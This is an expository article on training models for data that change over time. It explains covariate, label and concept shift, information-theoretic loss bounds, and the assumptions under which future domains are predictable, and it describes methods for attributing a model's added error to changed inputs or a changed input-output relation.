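# Training models for data that changes over time: domain generalisation under covariate and concept shift

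## Background: how data change and what the model is asked to do

Temporal domain generalisation is the task of training a predictive model on data from past periods so that it stays accurate in a later period from which no data exist yet. For example, a bank fits a model to the loans of earlier years and applies it to this year's applicants. The mix of applicants may have changed since then, people with the same salary may have become more or less likely to repay, or both, and the model makes more mistakes on the new applications than on the old ones.

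In supervised learning, each example pairs an input X, such as what a bank recorded about a loan applicant, with an output Y, such as whether the applicant defaulted. Examples from one period follow a joint distribution P(X, Y), which assigns a probability to every combination of input and output. A domain, or environment, is a set of data drawn from one such distribution. Each domain can come from a different hospital or country, for example. When data change over time, each domain covers a period, such as a year.

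Ordinary training ignores the boundaries between domains. It pools all the past data and searches for the predictor f with the smallest total loss:

minimise over f: Σ_s Σ_(x,y)∈D_s ℓ(f(x), y)

Here D_s is the data from period s, and ℓ(f(x), y) is the penalty for predicting f(x) when the truth is y. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) because "risk" means expected loss under the true distribution, and the average over the data is an estimate of it. The estimate is reliable for future data only if future examples come from the same distribution as the pooled past data. Even when they do not, ERM is hard to outperform. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) cites several studies in which well-tuned ERM matched or outperformed methods designed for changed distributions, so any method that models change has to show a gain over ERM.

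### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution factorises in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the first product, P(X) is how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of each output for a given input, which is what a predictor tries to learn. In the second product, P(Y) is the share of each class, and P(X|Y) is how common each kind of input is within a class. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) ties each product to a direction of causation. The first suits problems where the input determines the output. The paper's example is credit card fraud, which depends on the user's behaviour. The second suits problems where the output produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms.

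Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, describe a business that makes predictions from its customers' socio-economic details while its customer base changes. The right prediction for any particular customer stays the same, but the model can still perform worse because it learns the relation well only where it has seen enough examples. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a classifier to predict employment from the census records of people aged 25 or under, then applied it to the general population, where it reached 66% accuracy. Refitting on more people of all ages raised that to 73%. In a milder version, the training data contained too many young people, and reweighting the existing records was enough to raise accuracy from 69%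 to 80%.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, flu is more common in winter, but its symptoms are the same all year. Suppose that fever with a cough occurs in 80% of patients who have flu and 10% of those who do not. If 5% of patients have flu in summer and 40% have it in winter, the probability that a patient with these symptoms has flu is 30% in summer and 84% in winter.

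Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input requires a different prediction. Webb and colleagues give the example of tax law, where the attributes of a compliant taxpayer change when the law changes.

These categories overlap. In the flu example, only the share of patients with flu changed, yet P(Y|X) rose from 30% to 84%. A change in P(Y|X) can also change P(Y) and P(X|Y). Webb and colleagues imagine two products, a and b, each making up half of output and each with a 10% defect rate. If an improvement halves a's defect rate, the mix of products stays the same, but the overall defect rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, and a's share of the defective items falls from a half to a third. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, state the general rule that a change in any one of the four distributions forces a change in at least one other. The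 term "label shift" is therefore useful mainly for its added condition that P(X|Y) is unchanged, which means that only the class proportions need correcting.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid the overlap by definition, allowing covariate shift only where inputs cause outputs and label shift only where outputs cause inputs. Webb and colleagues doubt that this restriction is very useful, because in many real tasks some inputs cause the output, some result from it and others only share a cause with it. In loan data, for example, income affects repayment, while a missed phone bill may have the same cause as a default.

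Researchers disagree more sharply about cases where P(X) and P(Y|X) change together. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set these cases aside as rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, describes them as frequent in real applications, and most later work agrees. The older view that they can't be solved still holds when the change is arbitrary. Temporal methods make progress only by assuming that the change follows a pattern that can be learned from past data.

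### Two meanings of "concept drift"

Many authors use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution over time. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) define it that way in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, as do Webb and colleagues, Bayram and colleagues, and, in current work on the temporal task, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *FreKoo++*. Others use the term only for a change in P(Y|X), as in *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural architectures handle change over time, and *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026), on recurrent networks. Gama and colleagues' survey contains both usages. Its abstract describes drift as a change in the relation between input and target, but its formal definition covers every change in the joint distribution and uses "real" drift for changes in P(Y|X).

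Related terms are also used inconsistently. "Virtual drift" usually means a change in P(X), but Gama and colleagues trace the term to a 1993 paper in which it meant an apparent change caused by incomplete data. Only some definitions of covariate shift require P(Y|X) to stay fixed.

*Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (Bai, Ling and Zhao, 2022) uses "concept drift" for both bank data in which the relationship between the features and default changes, and a stream of Twitter data in which users' ages shift over the years. The first is a change in P(Y|X), but the second, as described, is a change in the inputs. A method said to handle "concept drift" may therefore have been tested on only one of these changes. From here on, "concept shift" always means a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes.

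### When a cause goes unrecorded

Which type of shift has occurred depends on which variables the data collector recorded as X. A hypothetical lender's applicants either rent or own their homes and have either low or high incomes, and the default rate in each of these four groups never changes. Between an early year and a late year, a larger share of the renters who apply have low incomes.

| Applicants | Default rate, both years | Number, early year | Number, late year |
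|---|---|---|---|
| Renters, low income | 20% | 200 | 400 |
| Renters, high income | 5% | 300 | 100 |
| Owners, low income | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Owners, high income | 2% | 400 | 400 |

When the lender records both columns, this is a pure covariate shift, because the mix of applicants has changed but the relation between applicant and default has not. Now suppose the lender never asked about income. Of the 500 renters in the early year, 40 + 15 = 55 defaulted. Of the 500 in the late year, 80 + 5 = 85 defaulted.

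| Applicants, income unrecorded | Number, early year | Number, late year | Default rate, early year | Default rate, late year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 500 | 500 | 11% | 17% |
| Owners | 500 | 500 | 3.6% | 3.6% |

P(X) is now identical in the two years and P(Y|X) differs, which makes the same events a pure concept shift. The reason is visible in the formula for the recorded relation, where U is the missing variable:

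P_t(Y|X) = Σ_u P(Y|X, U=u) P_t(U=u|X)

The first factor is constant over time. The second, the mix of incomes among applicants who look alike on paper, is not.

Cai and colleagues built a case of this kind from real census records. They trained an employment classifier on data from West Virginia, leaving out the education column, and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and their analysis attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y|X). When they added education and refitted the classifier on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The same arithmetic applies when the domains are years instead of states.

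Reddy and colleagues consider the harder case where the hidden variable affects both X and Y. A change in its distribution can then produce covariate, label and concept shift at once. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X inside every domain, but a linear regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope because the average of the hidden variable differed between domains. Three methods designed for changed distributions made similar errors. Giving the regression summary statistics of each domain's inputs, such as their mean and spread, recovered the positive slope.

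Observing a change in P(Y|X) therefore does not show what caused it. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) lists three possibilities: the mechanism itself changed, the distribution of a hidden common cause changed, or the selection of cases distorted the relation. All three look the same in the data but call for different remedies. The lender above would do better to start asking about income than to fit a new model of renters every year. Where nobody can record the missing cause, a model can still try to track its effects over time, and much of the work on temporal generalisation takes this approach.

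### The temporal task

The general form of domain generalisation does not use the order of the domains. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) defines the task as using data from some training domains to find the predictor whose worst expected loss over all possible domains is smallest. Its running example is a model trained on tissue images from several hospitals and meant for hospitals not in the training data. No predictor can succeed on arbitrary new domains, so every method needs some assumption about how the domains are related.

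In the temporal version, part of that assumption comes from when the data were collected. Training data consist of labelled domains D_1, …, D_T, collected at times t_1 to t_T, each drawn from its own distribution P_t(X, Y). The aim is a predictor with low expected loss under the distribution of a target domain later than t_T. Bai and colleagues state explicitly that training cannot use any future data, not even unlabelled inputs. The predictor can be fixed, or it can take the form g(x; θ(t)), where the parameters θ depend on time. Yu and colleagues distinguish a discrete form, in which periods are evenly spaced and the target is the next period, from a continuous form, in which data arrive at irregular times and the target can be any later moment.

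Three neighbouring tasks allow more information or pursue another goal:

- In domain adaptation, unlabelled inputs from the target domain are available during training. The bank would already hold this year's application forms, though not the outcomes. It could see a change in P(X) directly, but a change in P(Y|X) would remain invisible without further assumptions.
- Retraining uses new labels. Gama and colleagues describe the cycle: predict, wait for the true answer, measure the loss, update the model. They add that the answers may come late or never.
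- Continual learning is concerned with what a model retains of old tasks while it learns new ones. Bayram and colleagues describe the conflict, the stability–plasticity dilemma, as one between keeping knowledge that may become relevant again and replacing what is out of date. In the temporal task, accuracy on D_1 counts for nothing except as a means to accuracy after t_T.

In practice, these tasks follow one another. A temporal method has to keep the model accurate until new data arrive, so it is most useful when labels are slow to arrive, as with loans that take years to default. It may add little when labels arrive the next day, because the model can soon be retrained.

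Research on concept drift and research on domain generalisation developed separately. Concept drift research goes back to Schlimmer and Granger in 1986 and Widmer and Kubat in the 1990s, and mostly studied models that learn from a continuous stream of data. The term "covariate shift" dates from around 2000, and "dataset shift" comes from a 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and others. By then, terminology was so inconsistent that Moreno-Torres and colleagues could list six competing names for dataset shift alone. Domain generalisation developed during the 2010s, largely around domains with no natural order. Researchers first took time into account in domain adaptation. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found very little earlier work on temporal domain generalisation itself: a 2020 method called S-MLDG, which trained on the domains in every possible order and so discarded the information in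 their sequence, and Gradient Interpolation (2021), which trained a network to extrapolate a short way ahead. Bai and colleagues' own method, DRAIN, forecasts the parameters of a future network. Later work, including that of Yu and colleagues, addressed the continuous form of the task.

### Gradual, periodic and abrupt change

Any of the three shifts can happen quickly or slowly, once or repeatedly. Webb and colleagues define these patterns using a distance D(t, u) between the distributions at times t and u. Change is gradual if the distance across every short interval stays below a small bound, and abrupt if the whole transition happens within a short interval. It is periodic (they call it cyclical) if the same distributions return in the same order. Gama and colleagues illustrate gradual change with a chemical plant sensor that slowly wears out, and abrupt change with a replacement sensor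 that has a different calibration. Seasonal weather is the standard example of periodic change.

The analyst chooses the bounds, and their effect depends on the length of a domain. A law that takes effect in one day is an abrupt change in daily data. In yearly data, the change falls inside a single domain, which then mixes two relations, although the formal task treats each domain as a sample from one distribution. "Gradual" can also mean that the old and new states alternate while the new one slowly takes over. Gama and colleagues give the example of a reader who moves from news about houses to news about holiday homes but keeps going back for a while.

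When change is periodic, the most recent data can be a poor guide to what comes next. A shop's data for this December may resemble last December's more than November's. Yu and colleagues argue that most temporal methods assume smooth, incremental change from one period to the next and do badly near the turning points of a cycle. Real data streams often combine a trend, a cycle and noise.

Most research on concept drift assumes that change is unpredictable and develops methods that react after it occurs. Temporal domain generalisation depends on at least part of the change being predictable. Webb and colleagues consider change inherently predictable only when it is cyclical and some quantity is fixed, such as the length of the cycle or the date on which a phase begins. Extrapolating a steady trend requires the further assumption that it will continue. None of these methods can predict a market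 crash that shows no sign in D_1 to D_T, and the model can then be adapted only once new labels arrive.

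## What must hold for future data to be predictable

No method can learn the future from past data alone, because the same past can lead to more than one future. Suppose inputs lie evenly around a circle and a straight boundary through the centre divides them into two classes. The boundary turns 18 degrees each period, so its angles over five past periods were 0, 18, 36, 54 and 72 degrees. The distribution of the inputs stays the same, which makes this a pure concept shift. A model that places the boundary d degrees from its true position misclassifies two opposite wedges of d degrees each, or 2d/360 = d/180 of the inputs. An 18-degree error therefore misclassifies 10% of the inputs.

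Ordinary training on the pooled data (ERM) learns a boundary at 36 degrees, its position in the middle period. Even a very flexible model learns this boundary, because each input changed class at most once during the five periods, so its most common label is the one it had in the middle period. The last-domain baseline uses 72 degrees, and a model that extrapolates the rotation uses 90.

| Boundary used | Error if the next angle is 90° | Error if the boundary turns back to 54° |
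|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 36° | 30% | 10% |
| Last-domain, 72° | 10% | 10% |
| Extrapolated, 90° | 0% | 20% |

The training data are identical in the two futures, so any learning procedure produces the same model in both. But the true labels in the two futures differ on 36/180 = 20% of the inputs, and whichever class the model assigns to one of those inputs is wrong in one future or the other. So its error rates in the two futures must add up to at least 20%. The last-domain and extrapolated boundaries both reach that minimum and differ only in how they split the 20% between the two futures. More examples from the five past periods would locate the old boundaries more precisely, but they would not show which future will occur. The same argument applies to any past that has two possible continuations.

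If the boundary continues to turn with probability p and reverses otherwise, the extrapolated boundary has an expected error of 20(1 − p)% and the last-domain boundary has an expected error of 10%, so extrapolation is better only if p is above one half. If the boundary stops at 72 degrees, the last-domain model makes no errors and the extrapolated one is wrong on 10% of inputs.

### How much a fixed predictor must lose

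When P(Y|X) changes, no single predictor of Y from X can be right in every period, and information theory puts a number on the loss. It uses the log loss, −log₂ q, where q is the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. Giving the true outcome a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one quarter costs 2 bits. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra log loss from predicting with a distribution Q when the data follow P:

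KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_z P(z) log₂ [P(z) / Q(z)]

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

Now pick an example at random from all the periods. Let Z = (X, Y) be the example and D the period it came from. The mutual information I(Z;D) is the average KL divergence between one period's distribution and the distribution of all periods pooled:

I(Z;D) = E[log₂ P(Z|D) / P(Z)]

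Equivalently, it measures how much an example reveals about its period. If all periods are alike, it is zero. Since P(Z|D) = P(X|D) P(Y|X,D) and P(Z) = P(X) P(Y|X), the logarithm splits into a sum:

I(Z;D) = E[log₂ P(X|D) / P(X)] + E[log₂ P(Y|X,D) / P(Y|X)]
= I(X;D) + I(Y;D|X)

The term I(X;D) measures covariate shift and I(Y;D|X) measures concept shift. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, used this identity to compare training data with test data. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, extended it to any number of domains.

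Let Q(Y|X) be any predictor that does not receive the period. Its average excess loss, compared with a predictor that knows the true relation in every period, splits in the same way:

E[log₂ P(Y|X,D) / Q(Y|X)]
= E[log₂ P(Y|X,D) / P(Y|X)] + E[log₂ P(Y|X) / Q(Y|X)]
= I(Y;D|X) + KL(P(Y|X) ‖ Q(Y|X))
≥ I(Y;D|X)

The last step holds because KL divergence is never negative. The excess loss equals I(Y;D|X) when Q is the pooled relation P(Y|X), which ERM with log loss approaches given enough data. A larger network or better optimisation can't lower the excess loss below I(Y;D|X).

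In the turning example, I(X;D) is zero. Over the five past periods, 60% of the inputs kept the same label, 20% had one label in four periods and the other in one, and 20% had one label in three periods and the other in two. When the period is unknown, the label's entropy is 0.72 bits in the four-to-one group and 0.97 bits in the three-to-two group. The floor is therefore 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.97 ≈ 0.34 bits per example.

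The floor can also be very low. In the earlier example of the lender who did not record income, I(Y;D|X) is about 0.003 bits per applicant, so a fixed model loses little on average despite the concept shift. If the lender records income, I(Y;D|X) falls to zero and the shift is entirely covariate shift, with I(X;D) at about 0.06 bits. Covariate shift alone imposes no floor, because one predictor can be right for every input in every period.

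Federici and colleagues proved a related bound for two domains. If training and test data carry equal weight, the excess losses on the two add up to at least 2 I(Y;D|X). Suppose a model trains only on the period at 72 degrees and the next angle is 90. The labels change on 10% of inputs, so I(Y;D|X) is 0.1 bits and the excess losses total at least 0.2 bits. A model that gives each class a probability of one half inside the changed wedges reaches this minimum, with a loss of 0.1 bits in each period. A model that assigns probability 1 to the correct labels throughout the training period has zero loss there but infinite log loss in the next period.

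These bounds concern averages over domains, so the pooled model can still do well in a particular future period. For example, it would be perfect if the boundary swung back to 36 degrees. Applying the bounds to the future requires assigning probabilities to future domains. Dong and colleagues assume that training and test domains come from one distribution over domains, and that the test domains are independent of the training domains. That independence is doubtful for consecutive periods because next year's data usually depend on this year's, and temporal methods rely on this dependence.

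### Why the time helps, and why it is not enough

The bound does not apply to a predictor Q(Y|X,t) that also takes the time t as input, because it can use a different relation in each period. If each relation matches P(Y|X,D), the excess loss is zero. In the turning example, such a model needs to learn only that the angle is 18(t − 1) degrees.

*Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) describes this step as enlarging the input space to include time. On this view, the concept shift becomes a covariate shift, because the relation between (X, t) and Y is fixed and only the inputs change. The shift is extreme, since every future example has a value of t that never occurred in training. Federici and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions in the model, training data guarantee nothing about inputs that have zero probability in training. For example, a flexible network can fit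 all five past boundaries perfectly and still predict anything at t = 6.

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, worked out when knowing the time is enough to predict future data. In one of their examples, a sequence of zeros and ones, the probability of a one is, say, 20% at odd times and 80% at even times. A predictor that ignores time has an error rate of 50%, while one that predicts zero at odd times and one at even times has an error rate of 20%. They also proved that for some random processes ERM without time does no better than chance, and that for others it beats chance but never reaches the lowest achievable error.

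Their time-aware version of ERM chooses among sequences of predictors, one for each moment. They proved that its error approaches the lowest achievable one, given enough history, under these conditions:

- The data come from one of a finite family of possible processes.
- The set of candidate sequences grows with the data and eventually contains some that are nearly as good as possible.
- A candidate's average loss on past data approaches its long-run future loss, and does so uniformly across the candidates.

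The requirement that past loss reveal future loss is an assumption about the future. After five periods of the turning example, "turn 18 degrees every period" and "turn back after 72 degrees" both have zero past loss, but their future losses differ. If the list of possible processes contains only finitely many reversal dates, a long enough history will identify the right process. This guarantee holds only in the limit of a long history and does not cover the sixth period.

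The experiments of De Silva and colleagues fit this reading. In one, the label alternated every 20 steps between the sign of a number and the opposite sign. The error of a network with time as an input fell towards zero, while the error of a network trained on all past data without the time stayed much higher. The researchers built their own tasks because the data in standard continual-learning benchmarks do not change predictably. They also encoded time as sines and cosines, which is itself an assumption about the future that suits a cycle but fits a steady trend poorly.

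Even if the law governing the data is known and never changes, we may be able to predict only the near future. De Silva and colleagues consider a two-state process that stays in its current state with probability θ at each step. With θ = 10%, it usually switches. The best forecast is wrong 10% of the time one step ahead, 18% two steps ahead and about 45% ten steps ahead. In the long run it is no better than chance. This loss of accuracy matters most for the continuous form of the temporal task, where the target may lie far ahead.

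### Assumptions that narrow the future

Every temporal method excludes some continuations of the past. The usual assumptions differ in how much they exclude, as the turning example shows.

| Assumption | Form in the example | Possible angles after 72° |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded steps | The boundary turns at most 18° per period, either way | 54° to 90° |
| Slowly changing rate | The turn differs by at most 2° from the previous one | 88° to 92° |
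| Low-dimensional change | The boundary stays straight and passes through the centre | Any angle, but only one number to forecast |
| Stable law | The boundary makes the same turn every period | 90° |

**Bounded steps.** Much of the theory assumes that consecutive domains are similar, meaning that d(P_t, P_{t+1}) ≤ ε for some distance d between distributions. *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder* (Qin, Wang and Li, 2022) assumes this for data with both covariate and concept shift. The condition limits the size of a change but not its direction. Both futures in the example satisfy it, since 54 and 90 degrees are equally far from 72.

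Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) proved this in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, using the same boundary on a circle. Before each period, a fair coin toss determines whether the boundary turns left or right. With steps of 18 degrees, the two possible boundaries disagree on 20% of the inputs, and the learner has to predict before it knows the result of the toss. Its expected error is therefore at least 10%, whatever its method. The last-domain boundary achieves exactly 10%, so no model of change can improve on it on such data.

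Bounded steps do support methods that rely on recent data. Hanneke and colleagues study a learner that receives one labelled example at a time, while the correct label changes on at most a fraction Δ of inputs at each step. If the learner fits the last m examples, increasing m gives it more data but also more outdated labels. With the best m, the error is at most of order √(dΔ), up to a logarithmic factor, where d measures the complexity of the candidate boundaries. The error is therefore small when the steps are small. Hanneke and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves a similar guarantee without knowing Δ in advance.

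That learner gets a new label after every prediction, whereas a temporal model may have to wait several periods for labels while the permitted changes add up. If the boundary can turn by up to 18 degrees each period, then after five periods without labels it could be 90 degrees from its last known position, and the last-domain model could be wrong on half the inputs. *Evolving Domain Generalization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) similarly criticises guarantees based on small distances, which become uninformative as the data move further from where they began.

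**Smooth change.** A smoothness assumption can limit either the size of each change or how quickly the rate of change varies. Qin and colleagues use the first kind, adding a constraint that keeps the hidden variables inferred for one period close to those of the period before. Like other limits on step size, this does not determine the direction of change. The second kind is much stronger. If each turn can differ from the previous one by at most 2 degrees, the next angle lies between 88 and 92, and the extrapolated boundary is wrong on at most 1.1% of inputs. This assumption rules out a sudden reversal from +18 to −18 degrees. The uncertainty still grows with the horizon. Five periods ahead, the angle could be off by 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30 degrees, an error of 17%.

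**Low-dimensional change.** Five periods are enough to fit a trend in the example because one number, the angle, describes the boundary. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and five observations of each would reveal little about how they change together. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) therefore assumes that the best updates to a pretrained model follow a path in a low-dimensional space. Its method uses the same set of directions for every period and varies only a small core over time. This makes it feasible to forecast from a short history, but the path can still reverse direction, as the angle can in the example.

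**A stable law of change.** Assuming that one rule carries each period to the next, including the step into the future, does fix the direction of change. *Foresee What You Will Learn* (2023) assumes a single transformation that works for every pair of consecutive domains, and gives tomorrow's stock market as a case where prediction is extremely hard. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one expects something near 400 after 100, 202 and 301, but −20, 1300 and 4 have no obvious successor. The changes may be large as long as they are regular.

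Wang and colleagues formalise this as λ-consistency, and Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing across Temporal Domains with Koopman Operators*, adapt it to laws that act on learned features. Take a rule that forecasts each period's distribution from the one before, and let δ_i be the KL divergence between the real distribution of period i and its forecast. Choose the rule whose worst δ_i, over past and future periods, is smallest. The environment is λ-consistent if no two of the resulting values differ by more than λ. In simplified form, and with natural logarithms in the KL divergence, the bound of Zeng and colleagues is:

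target error ≤ error on the forecast domain + G √((δ̄ + λ) / 2)

Here δ̄ is the average forecast error over the past periods and G is the range of the loss. The bound holds because the model's error on the real target can exceed its error on the forecast target by at most G √(δ/2), where δ is the forecast error for the target period, and λ-consistency implies that δ ≤ δ̄ + λ.

For a given rule, we can estimate δ̄ from past data, but not λ, because it depends on the target period. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that λ is unobservable. The bound therefore usefully restates the assumption as a requirement that the rule forecast the next period about as well as it forecast earlier ones.

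A small λ indicates that future domains are predictable only if the forecast errors are also small. Zeng and colleagues interpret a small λ as a sign of predictability without this condition. Suppose the allowed rules are fixed turns, and the boundary turns by +18 degrees four times, reaching 72 degrees, and then by −18, back to 54. The fixed turn with the smallest worst error is zero. It misses every boundary by exactly 18 degrees, so the errors are equal and λ is zero. This "perfectly consistent" rule predicts that the boundary will stay where it was in the last domain, as the last-domain baseline does. A learner that saw only the first five periods would have chosen a turn of 18 degrees and missed the next boundary by 36.

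Where a stable law exists, using it can improve accuracy. Both groups tested their methods on rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each domain is rotated 15 degrees further than the last. Standard domain generalisation methods lost accuracy on the outermost domains, at 0 and 75 degrees, and the methods that modelled the rotation outperformed them by a margin that grew with distance. But the constant rotation was built into this dataset, so the result doesn't show how often real data follow such a law.

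An analyst can check part of the assumption on past data by hiding the period at 72 degrees and fitting the rule to the first four periods. Therule's forecast for the hidden period can then be compared with a baseline that reuses the last of those four boundaries, at 54 degrees. In the example, the rule has no error and the baseline has 10%. If a rule fails this test, the analyst has little reason to trust it for the next period. Passing is weaker evidence, because the rule would pass whether the boundary later continued to 90 degrees or turned back.

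Time may also be only a proxy for the real cause of change. *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that ordering domains by time reduces the task to extrapolating a sequence, which good tools exist for, but loses information when several factors drive the change. If the boundary's angle depends on temperature, and temperature rose during all five periods, a rule based on time fails as soon as the weather cools, but a model that receives the temperature as input could still predict correctly.

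The remaining evidence has to come from knowledge of what produces the data. A chemical sensor that is wearing out will probably keep wearing out until someone replaces it, so extrapolation is reasonable until then. A lender whose default rates rose during a recession has no comparable reason to expect the rise to continue at the same pace.

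## Finding out whether the inputs or the input-output relation has changed

When a model makes more mistakes on a later year than on the years it was trained on, an analyst needs labelled data from both periods to tell how much of the increase comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed input-output relation. Labels for next year are not available yet, so an analyst preparing a model for next year has to train on all past years except the latest and find out why the error rose on that one. The information identity in the previous section measures the size of each shift, whereas this analysis measures how much each shift adds to a particular model's error.

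### Why the order of the changes matters

Suppose a fixed model has these error rates on two groups of cases:

| Group | Share of cases, past | Share of cases, new | Error rate, past | Error rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 30% | 40% |

Total error rises by 11 points, from 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14% to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25%. If we change the mix of groups first and keep the old error rates, total error becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20%, so the inputs account for 6 points and the relation for 5. If we change the relation first and keep the old mix, total error becomes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16%, so the relation accounts for 2 points and the inputs for 9.

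Both calculations are correct. Group B's growth would have raised the overall error rate by 6 points if the groups' error rates had stayed the same, and the rise in B's error rate would have added 2 points if the mix had stayed the same. The other 3 points are an interaction that arises only because both changes happened. B's share rose by 30 percentage points and its error rate by 10, and 0.3 × 10 = 3. Each calculation includes these 3 points in the effect of whichever change comes second.

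Published methods settle this in different ways. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) changes the inputs first. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which covers failing credit models, also tests for changes in the applicants first and attributes whatever remains to the relation. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. In the example, this rule attributes 7.5 points to the inputs and 3.5 to the relation.

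In every case, the relation's part is 10 points multiplied by group B's share of the reference distribution, the population on which we compare the old and new relations. That share is 20% with the past mix and 50% with the new one, and the Shapley value corresponds to 35%, halfway between. For a model that will stay in use, the new mix is usually the most relevant, because it gives the error that future users would avoid if the old relation returned. But it requires knowing the old error rate on inputs that may have been rare in the past.

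### Comparing the periods on the inputs they share

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky's method avoids this difficulty by comparing the two relations on inputs that are common in both periods. Let P be the past distribution and Q the new one, with input densities p(x) and q(x). Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss on input x in each period. The shared distribution S has the density

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

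which is high where both periods have many examples and zero where either has none. The change in loss then splits into three parts:

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ]
= (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P])  (inputs, from the past mix to the shared mix)
+ E_S[R_Q − R_P]  (relation)
+ (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])  (inputs, from the shared mix to the new mix)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the total change. Nobody has a sample from S, but an analyst can imitate one by reweighting the records from each period:

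1. Compute the model's average loss on the new records and on past records that it did not train on. Using its training records would make overfitting look like shift.
2. Pool the inputs from both periods and train a classifier to predict which period each came from. Let π(x) be its probability that x is new, and α the share of new records in the pool.
3. Give each past record the weight π / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)] and each new record the weight (1 − π) / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)].
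4. Compute the weighted average loss in each period, dividing by the sum of that period's weights. These averages estimate E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q].
5. Subtract neighbouring values to get the three parts.
6. Repeat the calculation on resampled records to get standard errors.

With 1,000 records from each period in the two-group example, the classifier gives a probability of being new of 0.5/1.3 = 38% for group A and 0.5/0.7 = 71% for group B. When the samples are the same size, these probabilities can serve as the weights for past records. The 800 past records from A then have a total weight of 308 and the 200 from B a total of 143, so B makes up 32% of the shared distribution. Weighting the new records by one minus the same probabilities gives the same mix. The model's error on this mix is 16.3% under the old relation and 19.5% under the new one. The three parts of the increase in error are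 therefore 2.3 points for the change in inputs from the past to the shared distribution, 3.2 for the change in the relation, and 5.5 for the change in inputs from the shared to the new distribution.

The shared distribution can be defined in other ways. Using the smaller of p(x) and q(x) at each input would put B's share at 29% and the relation's part at 2.9 points. Cai and colleagues found that such choices made little difference to their conclusions.

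They tested the method on the census cases described earlier, where they had constructed the shift and so knew the right answer. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with standard errors between about 0.3 and 1.3.

| Training data and target | Inputs, past to shared | Relation | Inputs, shared to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education unrecorded | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
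| People aged 25 or under to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many young people to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The method identified the right kind of shift each time. Cai and colleagues also suggest reweighting existing data if the past-to-shared input part is large, and collecting new examples if the shared-to-new input part is large. The last row fits this advice poorly. Its shared-to-new part is larger, yet reweighting the existing records raised accuracy by 11 points. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between the two input parts can be somewhat arbitrary, so it is safer to add them together and examine the overlap separately.

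The part attributed to the relation is an average, so it can be near zero even if P(Y|X) has changed, because better performance on one group can cancel out worse performance on another. The result also depends on which variables count as inputs, as in the example of the lender who did not record income.

The attribution can also depend on the features a network learns. Cai and colleagues examined two classifiers of land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One used ERM, and the other, a domain adversarial neural network (DANN), also used unlabelled later images to learn features with similar distributions in both periods. Each lost about 7 points of accuracy. For ERM, the whole loss came from changes in the distribution of its features. For DANN, only 1.7 points came from such changes, and 5.3 came from a change in the relation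 between features and labels. DANN had made the feature distributions more similar, but it was no more accurate than ERM on the later images.

### Limited overlap between periods

Now suppose that group B made up only 2% of past cases and everything else stays the same. Total error rises from 10.4% to 25%. B makes up about 5% of the shared distribution, so the method attributes only 0.5 points of the rise to the change in the relation and 14 to the change in the inputs. But the model's error rate on B still rose by 10 points, and B is now half of all cases, so the new relation adds 5 points to total error at the new mix. The method's figure is much smaller because the shared distribution consists mostly of group A.

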